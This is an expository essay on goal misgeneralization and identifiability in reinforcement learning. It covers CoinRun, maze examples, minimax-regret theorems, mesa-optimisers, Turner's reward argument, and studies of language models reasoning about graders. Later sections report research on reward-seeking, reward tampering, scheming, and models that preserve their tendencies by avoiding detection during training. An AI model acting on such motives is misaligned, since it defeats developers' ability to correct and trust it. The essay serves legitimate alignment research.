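# What formal models of goal identifiability miss about trained networks

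## What formal models of goal identifiability assume

An agent's goal is identifiable if only one goal is consistent with the evidence about the agent. This matters in reinforcement learning, which builds software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, the training process gives its behaviour a numerical score called the training reward, and an update rule makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Engineers choose the reward, but they shape the program's goal only indirectly, and several different goals may lead to exactly the behaviour that earned the reward. A formal model of identifiability describes the environment, the reward and the agent mathematically. Researchers use it to work out which goals fit the training record, and under what conditions only the goal the engineers intended fits.

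Much of the recent work grew out of a practical worry that a system may behave well throughout training and then use its skills to pursue a different goal. The models share a few terms, which are easiest to introduce with a toy problem.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. A *level* is one complete layout of the maze, including the walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. The mouse follows a *policy*, a rule that turns what it observes into actions. In the cases of interest, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters. A *reward function* assigns a number to every transition, which consists of a state, the action the mouse takes there and the state that follows. Here the number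 is +1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The paper uses "goal" and "reward function" interchangeably because the reward function defines success.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a goal $R$ is its expected return, the sum of the rewards it collects with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

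The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so a short route to the cheese has a higher return than a long one. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. If the best route has a return of 0.9 and the mouse's route has a return of 0.3, the mouse's regret is 0.6. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy has a return of 0 and therefore a regret of 0. Averaging over levels also requires the *training distribution*, which specifies how often each level comes up.

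Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all training levels. "Go to the top-left corner" is then a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but not elsewhere. A mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that heads for the cheese take the same shortest paths and earn the same reward when the cheese is in the corner, but they can differ when it is somewhere else.

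### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the founding demonstration that trained networks fall into this gap. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, which is 10. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

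Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran competently to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Random placement in as few as 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so a score above zero is little evidence that the agent is pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random starting points, and added a control in which the coin was invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins by accident.

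It is harder to tell what the agent was pursuing instead. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behaviour in the ordinary test levels. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by building levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which favours "move right". Further observation in the ordinary levels could not have distinguished the two goals, because both lead to the same behaviour there.

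### Goals consistent with training

Shah and colleagues give the most general definition of when a goal fits a model's behaviour. A goal is consistent with the behaviour in some setting if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. Goals consistent with the model's behaviour in the training setting are training goals, and those consistent with its behaviour in the test setting are test goals. Each setting may have several. The definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

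Their flight-booking example is small enough to write out the whole set of goals consistent with training. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and looks for weights on three features (cost, number of stops, whether the flight is at night) that predict her choices. The data consist of two decisions. In one, Alice takes a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. In the other, she takes a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. Each rejected flight yields one inequality. Two of the four coincide, and the rest reduce to

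$$\theta_{\text{stops}}\le 3\theta_{\text{cost}},\qquad \theta_{\text{stops}}\le \theta_{\text{night}}-\theta_{\text{cost}},\qquad \theta_{\text{stops}}\le \theta_{\text{night}}+\theta_{\text{cost}}.$$

Alice's real weights on cost, stops and night flights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three, and stops most. These weights satisfy the inequalities, but so do (1, −5, 2), which describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights. An assistant that settles on the second set will book the flight Alice would like least. The data do not even establish that Alice dislikes stops, since (1, 2, 5) also fits. If Alice had once picked the cheaper of two flights that differed only in price, that choice would have excluded every positive weight on cost and therefore, by the first inequality, every positive weight on stops.

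However, no number of observations could separate the weights (−1, −5, −3) from (−2, −10, −6), because doubling every weight never changes a choice. Langosco and colleagues adopt a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 for inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Unidentifiability is *representational* when the goals, like the doubled weights, rank all policies alike and so never lead to different behaviour. It is *experimental* when the goals would lead to different behaviour in some situations, but the agent's observed behaviour is optimal under both. Only the experimental kind is dangerous, so it is reasonable to call a goal identifiable if observations determine it up to differences that never affect behaviour.

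Experimental unidentifiability can cause a failure called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earn little reward in the new situation while still acting like an optimiser, which they make precise by comparing goal-directed with undirected explanations of its movements. Shah and colleagues also require that the model still be capable of the intended task, which excludes systems that have simply lost their skills. For example, one agent got stuck when they turned its view of the world upside down, and they class this as an ordinary breakdown.

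### When distinguishing situations are rare

CoinRun is an extreme case, because no training level separated the coin from the end of the level. Real training data usually contain a few cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why a few may not be enough.

They sort levels by how much return a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose under the intended goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal; for the mouse, these are the levels with the cheese in the corner. A level is *distinguishing* by a margin $C$ if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. Other proxy-optimal policies may still do well on the same level. A mouse that has taken the shortest path to the corner has fully satisfied the proxy, whether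 it then sits there or wanders off and finds the cheese, but training has something to correct only if it sits there.

In the model, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, as is a larger share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment, meaning those the agent meets once it is in use. The goals are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds the exact optimum, so the model treats it as choosing some policy whose average training return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there for the intended goal.

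The proof builds that policy. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition loses nothing there. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, and the policy can lose at most the entire return, 1, in each. Its average training loss is therefore at most $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, so it passes. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

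Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, the tolerance is 2%, 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and $C$ is 0.5. If the highest possible return is 1, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance, and more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in deployment.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many distinguishing levels would be enough to rule out a corner-seeking policy. A policy that loses more than 0.5 in every distinguishing level loses more than $0.5\alpha$ on average in training. Once $\alpha$ reaches 4%, that average loss exceeds the 2% tolerance, so the policy is no longer near-optimal. Between 2% and 4%, the outcome depends on how much the policy loses in the distinguishing levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese in only some of those levels can remain near-optimal at higher values of $\alpha$, though it also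 does less damage.

### Training against the worst case

Average return hides rare failures because it weights them by how often they occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead study *minimax expected regret*, an objective that judges a policy by its regret on whichever mixture of levels makes that regret largest. This is like having an adversary who sees the policy and picks the levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps the cheese away from the corner until the mouse changes its behavior.

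If the adversary chose mazes to minimize the mouse's return, it could wall off the cheese, so that every policy scored zero and there was nothing to learn. Maximizing regret avoids this, because those mazes have zero regret.

According to the second theorem, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under the intended goal on the deployment distribution. In this model the policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can behave optimally in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of levels, including the deployment distribution. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret. In the worked example, a policy with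 near-optimal average return could lose more than 0.45, while one with near-minimal worst-case regret can lose at most 0.02.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the assumptions behind the guarantee. Engineers must be able to train in distinguishing levels once they have found them, and the reward signal must still be correct there, although unusual cases are where a reward function is likely to be wrong. If the adversary only approximates the worst case, the bound weakens in proportion to the error. If the policy cannot see everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, as when two levels look identical but call for opposite actions. The bound then loosens by the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and the unavoidable regret in deployment, because the objective gives no incentive to reduce regret on a distribution where it is already below the unavoidable worst-case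 regret. In their maze experiments, methods that approximate the objective resisted the proxy better than standard training did, though not in every case.

Another limit is that the theorem bounds only return. The proxy goal appears in the statement but plays no part in the proof, so a mouse that had memorised the best route through every possible layout would satisfy the theorem as well as one that looks for cheese. For most purposes this is a strength, because the result holds whether or not the network has anything worth calling a goal. But it guarantees good behaviour only on a specified space of levels.

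### Ambiguity that no reward removes

In June 2026 a second group, Friedl, Ward and colleagues, reached a related result by a different route. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* studies whether a system can be trained to report its beliefs honestly, including on matters its developers cannot check. It models the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables linked by cause and effect, in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are the utility it receives. A change of situation is a change in how some of the variables are determined. An agent maps each situation to a policy, and it is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if its policy is optimal in all of them.

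They define *goal-environment ambiguity* as follows: a training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. Two utility functions diverge substantially if, in some situation, every policy that maximises the second is very bad by the first, though the definition gives no numerical threshold for "very bad". The lemma concerns training strategies that may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function and a substantially divergent one, such a strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes.

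The proof again gives an example of an agent that fails, this time one that maximises the unintended utility in every situation. In training, its policies are also optimal for the intended utility, because the two utilities have the same optimal policies there, so the strategy may output this agent. In the situation where the utilities diverge, it does very badly by the intended one.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to an agent that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. If every verdict in training is right, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" both earn full marks on every example. The two goals give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. More feedback of the same kind does not help distinguish them, however accurate it is.

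The lemma covers the case where a proxy survives because nothing in training counts against it. It requires exact ambiguity, so it no longer applies if even one training level has the cheese outside the corner, however rarely that level appears. The first minimax-regret theorem allows such levels but requires a training process that stops short of the optimum, so that a proxy can survive when the evidence against it is too weak.

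### What the results leave open

All of these are claims about what may happen. In a remark next to their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues write, "rather than modeling inductive bias, we characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization". Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues likewise note that their framework does not predict in advance whether training will yield the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues put this limit in the premise of their lemma. They call a training strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. This describes the developers' ignorance and does not imply that the two agents are equally probable. If developers knew that a training method reliably produced cheese-seekers, the lemma would not apply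 to it.

This is reasonable for a proof of possibility, which requires only one bad policy within the tolerance. But if someone asks how worried to be about a particular network, or which kind of training data would make it safer, the answer depends on five idealisations.

1. *A goal is a function over states or transitions.* The reward function of the mouse assigns numbers to steps in a maze, and whatever the agent cares about must fit that form. Even the simple proxy "reach the corner for the first time" fits only after one adds to the state a flag that records whether the mouse has been there before. Friedl and colleagues allow utilities over any variables in their diagram, including the agent's own answers, and Shah and colleagues speak loosely of tasks. In each case the goal is still something one can write down apart from the network that pursues it.

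2. *One goal governs behaviour, and the agent pursues it near-optimally.* The troublesome mouse maximises the proxy in every level, and the troublesome agent of the lemma maximises one utility in every situation. Neither model has a place for an agent that seeks the corner on some days and the cheese on others, or that seeks nothing in particular. The second minimax-regret theorem is the exception, for the reason given above.

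3. *Only the final score decides what training returns.* Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as the discovery of an arbitrary policy within the tolerance. Two runs that met the same levels in opposite orders have, in this picture, the same set of possible results. Friedl and colleagues do include the initial agent and the data as inputs to training, but their definition of indifference then lets either outcome follow from any initial agent.

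4. *All near-optimal policies count alike.* The set of goals consistent with training has members and non-members, and no member is more probable than another. The weights (1, −5, 2) and (−1, −5, −3) stand on the same footing in the flight example, as do far more contrived solutions that no one would expect a learning algorithm to find. Langosco and colleagues regard this as the point on which most depends: since proxies are common in complex environments, whether a network learns one rests mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm.

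5. *Training starts from nothing, on a fixed distribution.* The first minimax-regret theorem takes one training distribution as given and has no term for what the network learned earlier. The worst-case objective relaxes half of this, because its adversary keeps changing the levels. Shah and colleagues give a case in which the agent itself does the changing. They let an agent learn to chop trees in a world that never resets, and as it grew better at chopping it cleared most of its forests, and so had to learn from a nearly treeless world that its own earlier success had produced.

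## Training reward, explicit objective and behavioural goal

The formal models of the mouse use one reward function both to score its behaviour in training and to represent the trained mouse's goal. These two can differ, and an observer who infers a goal from the mouse's movements is using "goal" in a third sense. The *training reward* is part of the training program. An *explicit objective* is a quantity that the network itself computes and uses to compare options. A *behavioural goal* is one that an observer attributes to the network because pursuing it would explain what the network does. Every network trained by reinforcement learning had a training reward, but some may have no explicit objective, and many have several behavioural goals that fit their behaviour equally well.

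The distinction between an explicit objective and a behavioural goal comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outward behaviour. For example, a designer may have searched through possible shapes to find a bottle cap that keeps water in, but the cap itself does no searching. When training produces a network that does search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and its explicit objective the mesa-objective.

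Hubinger and colleagues separately define the behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from what the system does. Arguably even a bottle cap has one, but it may be no more than "1 for doing what the cap in fact does, 0 otherwise", which the cap always maximises and which predicts nothing. They expect an optimiser to have a more informative behavioural objective, because its search pushes its actions in a consistent direction. They treat this as an assumption, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

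Later definitions departed from this one in two ways. Shah and colleagues require no internal representation. They borrow the intentional stance from philosophy, explaining a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In their examples, the model must score near-optimally on some non-trivial task, which rules out the bottle cap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) still requires goals to be represented inside the network, but is less strict about their form. A policy plans towards *internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Those outcomes may be represented in a separate component or implicitly in the network's weights.

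### Three mice in one room

Suppose the training maze is a three-by-three room with no inner walls and the cheese always in the top-left square. The mouse can start on any of the other eight squares. Three mice have learned to find the cheese.

The reflex mouse steps up if the way up is clear and otherwise steps left. The cheese planner has a map of the room. Before each move it simulates the possible routes, scores those that end at the cheese (higher for shorter ones), and takes the first step of the best route, preferring up when two routes tie. The corner planner works the same way, but it scores routes that end in the top-left square instead.

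In the training room, all three mice walk up to the top row and then left along it. This is a shortest route from every starting square, so all three have zero regret and earn the same reward. Two changes to the room distinguish them.

| Situation | Reflex mouse | Corner planner | Cheese planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room | Reaches corner and cheese | Reaches corner and cheese | Reaches corner and cheese |
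| New wall between the top-middle and top-left squares, start at bottom right | Sticks in the top-middle square | Detours, reaches corner and cheese in four moves | Detours, reaches corner and cheese in four moves |
| No wall, cheese at bottom right, start at top right | Goes to the empty corner | Goes to the empty corner | Goes to the cheese |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the four-move detour earns a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The reflex mouse earns nothing, and it gets stuck from six of the eight starting squares, because it ends up pushing against the new wall whenever it starts in the middle or right-hand column.

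Identifying a planner's goal means finding out which outcome its search scores. That goal is definite even if the mouse never leaves the training room, and someone who could read the network's computations might find it there. Someone who can only watch the mouse needs an experiment in which the two planners behave differently. Moving the cheese would distinguish them, but adding a wall would not, because both planners walk around it.

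The reflex mouse has no explicit objective. A search for one would find a pair of rules about walls. Its behavioural goal depends on which rooms are included. In the open room, its behaviour fits both "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". With the wall added, it fits neither, but it still fits "reach the top row", because the mouse takes a shortest route there from every start. Adding a wall above the bottom-left square would rule out that goal too.

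We cannot distinguish the reflex mouse from the corner planner by moving the cheese. The coin experiments in CoinRun have the same limit, since the agent that ignored the coin may have been planning to reach the right-hand side or may simply have been running.

Adding rules to the reflex mouse could work only in small rooms. A three-by-three room has 12 places to put an inner wall between neighbouring squares, which gives 4,096 layouts, and a table could hold the right move for each. A ten-by-ten room has 180 such places and more than 10⁵⁴ layouts, too many for any network to store an entry for each. A mouse that finds short routes in rooms it has never seen must therefore be computing something that serves the same function as search. Wide competence in unfamiliar layouts is fair evidence of planning, but it does not show how the network represents the outcome it plans for. Researchers have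 tried to learn more with numerical measures of goal-directedness and with probes that read a network's internal activity.

Some trained networks appear to plan. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues, which found signs that planning can emerge without an explicit planning component and carry over to problems harder than those in training. They also cite a car-racing network that Freeman and colleagues trained by reward alone, which learned to predict the results of its actions as a by-product. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much existing networks plan, so it is safest to assume that an arbitrary network could lie anywhere between the reflex mouse and the planners.

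### How reward enters the update

The training reward treats the three mice alike. The mathematics of learning shows how little of it reaches the network. *Policy-gradient* methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, change the network's parameters after it has acted. The simplest, REINFORCE, applies this update for each step $t$:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,G_t\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)$$

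Here $w$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for a small step size. The probability the network gave to its action $a_t$ in the observed situation $s_t$ is $\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)$. Moving the parameters slightly along the gradient $\nabla_w\log\pi_w$ makes that action more probable in that situation. $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, which the training program adds up afterwards. The return multiplies the parameter change but is not an input to the network, which receives only $s_t$.

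Suppose a mouse at a junction goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, where $w$ is its only parameter. At $w=0$ this probability is one half. The mouse goes right, finds the cheese and gets a return of 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-0.5=0.5$, so with a step size of 1 the parameter rises by $1\times0.9\times0.5=0.45$, and the probability of turning right next time is about 0.61. A return of 0.45 with a step size of 2 would have produced the same parameter value. The updated network therefore contains no record of which return and step size were used, or of the cheese.

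The update still has a close relation to reward. For a single decision the expected return is $J(w)=\sum_a\pi_w(a)\,G(a)$. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_w J=\sum_a\pi_w(a)\,G(a)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a),$$

which is the average of the update's direction over the actions the policy takes. On average, then, small updates climb towards higher expected return. It is correct to say that the training algorithm optimises reward, and this does not imply that the policy does.

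Practical versions, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), subtract from $G_t$ an estimate of the return the policy usually gets from that situation. The multiplier then measures how much better or worse the return was than expected. For each of the three mice in the training room, an accurate estimate makes the multiplier zero, so training doesn't change the mouse.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the common belief that a trained model satisfies the objective it was trained on. In their precise version, the model must do as well as any possible function across the whole range of situations it will meet in use. They divide the shortfall into three errors. *Approximation error* arises because a network of a given size cannot compute every function, just as the reflex mouse's two rules cannot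 express a detour. *Estimation error* arises because training covers only a sample of situations, such as rooms without inner walls. *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters for the data it has. Maier and colleagues argue that the assumption fails if any of these errors is above zero, and that in practice all three are.

They make a small mistake in treating all three errors, measured over the full range of situations, as at least zero. A training run that stops early can do better in new situations than the exact optimum for its training data. The optimisation error is then negative and may cancel some of the estimation error. The conclusion still holds, because nothing can cancel the approximation error. But it is weak, because a mouse that wastes one step in a thousand mazes violates the assumption, as does a mouse that ignores cheese.

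The lemma of Friedl and colleagues is more exposed to this criticism than the model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because it concerns agents that are exactly optimal in every training situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for a shortfall with their tolerance $\varepsilon$. In either case, the assumption is about how well an agent scores and doesn't determine what it aims at. For example, the reflex mouse satisfies the reward perfectly in the open room without aiming at anything.

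### Whether trained agents aim at reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues from the form of the training update that training will not, in general, produce *reward optimizers*. He defines these as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. This definition concerns only an agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

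1. In a policy-gradient method, reward acts by changing the network, so that some actions become more likely in some situations.
2. The change mostly builds on computations that the network already performs.
3. Early in training those computations concern the task. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot is acting on something like "if there is trash ahead, grab it".
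4. Training therefore strengthens trash-related computations well before the robot has any that concern the button.
5. A robot clever enough to understand the button will judge the plan of pressing it by the values it has acquired by then. Pressing would train it to press again and would leave less trash in the can, so it declines.

Turner concludes that reward will not be the agent's primary aim, though he expects the agent to have weaker, secondary values around reward. He adds that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of which outcomes are good.

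The premises differ in strength. The first is a fact about the update, and in 2023 Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn a policy without a separate model of how the world responds to actions. The second is a conjecture about how networks change. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, but later withdrew this as untrue in general. The update changes the parameters in the direction that most steeply raises an action's probability, and this may strengthen a computation that had little part in producing the action. The fourth follows only if the robot learns about trash before it learns about reward. The fifth applies only to an agent that can foresee the effects of its own training and already cares enough about something else to avoid them.

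Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who mostly do not pursue it. This shows that being selected for X does not imply wanting X, but it is weak evidence about what trained networks will want. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the same analogy, do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

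Another objection appeals to theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy. Turner answers that these guarantees depend on conditions that real agents do not meet. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, so a huge reward on the far side of the world eventually determines what the agent does at home. A real agent instead learns from what it has tried, and trying every action at least once would soon destroy it.

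Shah and colleagues report a case in which an agent could observe its reward but did not pursue it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, a partner bot always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that took a wrong route, the agent kept following, even though it could see its reward falling. Ignoring the reward signal had never lowered its reward in training, because the partner was always right. This supports Turner's account of how agents learn to pursue proxies, though only for one agent in one game.

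#### Reward estimates inside the network

Many networks do compute something about reward. In PPO, the estimate subtracted from the return usually comes from a *value head*, an extra output that learns to predict future reward and often shares layers with the policy. The policy does not ordinarily use this estimate to compare actions. Training uses it to set the size of the update, and the agent can act without it at run time. A value head alone therefore does not give an agent an explicit objective, although the shared layers may make information about reward available to the policy.

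Some agents choose actions using an estimate of reward. Ngo and colleagues give the example of PlaNet, which has three learned parts: a representation of the current state, a model of how actions change the state, and a model that predicts reward from the state. At each step it generates many possible action sequences, predicts the total reward of each, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals. Predicted reward is this agent's explicit objective in the full sense of Hubinger and colleagues. But the reward estimate is learned, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Ngo and colleagues note that better prediction of the world may then make matters worse, because the agent becomes more competent at pursuing the wrong objective.

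*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post that asks for proofs or experiments on the question, reports the writer Gwern's objection to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This seems right for planners like PlaNet, and Turner mostly concedes the point by restricting the claim to model-free methods. The remaining dispute is over how much of present AI is model-free. Post-training of language models commonly uses policy-gradient methods, which the update above describes well enough, but Turner's argument has a different problem there.

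#### Agents that know about reward

Premises 3 and 4 describe an agent that starts with no knowledge. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, some of which explains reinforcement learning, so it can already have the concept of reward when it starts its first graded task. If a computation about what the grader rewards helps produce a high-scoring answer, the update can strengthen it like any other useful computation. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in ways he had not yet tried to analyse.

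Varied training can also favour reward-seeking. Turner grants that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, only the mazes reinforce maze-related computations, while both tasks may reinforce reward-related ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) argues that when an AI meets a new kind of task for which it has no tailored habit, but knows which actions would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive leads it to take those actions. But developers may use only a few reward functions, in which case a collection of narrow motives, one per function, could score just as well. Such mixtures can also depend on context. The essay uses "motivation" to mean a model of the AI's behaviour and makes no claim about its mechanism, so the reward-seeker it describes has a behavioural goal but need not have an explicit objective.

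Ngo and colleagues add that reward is itself a number that some machine records. An agent might come to pursue that number, and tampering with the record scores well under any reward function, however carefully it is designed.

Even then, reward is only one of several goals that would fit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because the goal is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning, and that the same is true of similar goals. For example, a model might instead want its current tendencies to survive into deployment, and it would behave much like a reward-seeker in training. *The behavioral selection model* describes a case where the two would behave differently, in which developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful act. The reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while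 the other model declines so that it isn't detected.

### Language models that reason about their graders

Since 2025, evidence has accumulated that language models take account of grading. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how researchers trained two of the company's models to reason about a set of rules against covert misbehaviour before acting. Covert actions became far rarer in tests, but the researchers warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results.

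In March 2026, OpenAI researchers published a study of metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a task presents. Metagaming became more common during part of the reinforcement learning of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, before any safety training. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, which also occurred on tasks where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The researchers saw a similar increase in more recent training runs, and found that confirmed cases were rare in ordinary use.

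Written reasoning is poor evidence of what drives an action, since a model may mention the grader and then ignore it, or act on beliefs about the grader that never appear in its reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed the beliefs directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as mock papers and news articles. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding habit while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The score is how often the first copy shows the habit minus how often the second does. It is positive if the model follows the graders' preferences, negative if it follows the other authority's, and near zero if it follows neither.

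During o3's reinforcement learning, the score tended to move towards the grader, while comparisons between other authorities stayed flatter and near zero. In two tests, the later version's honesty also depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks it identified the right authority each time.

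This is stronger evidence than transcripts because the copies differed only in their belief about the grader and its rival. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants, even against its developer's wishes, and to that extent it counts against a broad reading of Turner's conclusion. However, the versions of the model studied had not yet had safety training, and the evidence leaves open whether grader approval is the model's main aim.

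Critics have disputed this interpretation. In the exchange around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant objects to the notion of reasoning "outside the narrative", because any capable model will consider hypotheses about where its input comes from. Such inference is part of understanding a request and is not by itself a sign that the model wants a high grade.

The experiment also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. Reading the model's reasoning seldom helps. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes such long chains of guesses about what the developers want the model to think they want that nearly any interpretation fits. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd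 number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4, as either kind of model would have.

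## Inferring a goal from behaviour or from activations

Moving the cheese distinguishes a mouse that seeks cheese from one that seeks the corner only if the mouse is competent, because an incompetent cheese-seeker may also end up in the corner. An observer who must infer both an agent's goal and how competently it pursues that goal may not be able to settle the question, however much behaviour they see. Looking inside the network removes some of this ambiguity but has its own difficulties.

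### Separating the planner from the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, paired with a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair fits an agent with policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of what the agent would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing.

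Consider a mouse at a junction that always goes left. At least three pairs fit it exactly:

- A rational mouse that values left. Its reward is 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and its planner picks the move with the higher reward.
- An anti-rational mouse that values right. Its reward is −1 for left and 0 for right, and its planner picks the move with the lower reward.
- A reflex with no values. Its reward is 0 everywhere, and its planner outputs "left" whatever reward function it receives.

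The same three constructions work for any policy. The reflex planner also ignores its reward function, so it can be paired with any reward function, including one that puts a huge value on cheese to the right. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Amin and Singh distinguished representational from experimental ambiguity, and Armstrong and Mindermann add this as a third kind. An observer can resolve experimental ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments, but that doesn't help here because the three left-going mice do the same thing in every environment.

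The mouse that runs to the empty corner may want the corner and get there efficiently, or it may want cheese and plan as if the cheese were always in the corner. Langosco and colleagues would call the first a misgeneralized goal, while the second is closer to a failure of capability. The difference matters because if engineers improved the mouse's perception without changing its goal, a mouse that wanted cheese would start finding it, while one that wanted the corner would just get there sooner.

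This ambiguity is harmless for a network that nobody changes, because pairs of planner and reward function that agree in every situation predict the same behaviour. It becomes harmful when someone alters the planner or builds a second system to serve the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with the second case, in which a machine infers what humans want by watching them. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy such a machine adopts without knowing the true reward function, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

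### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

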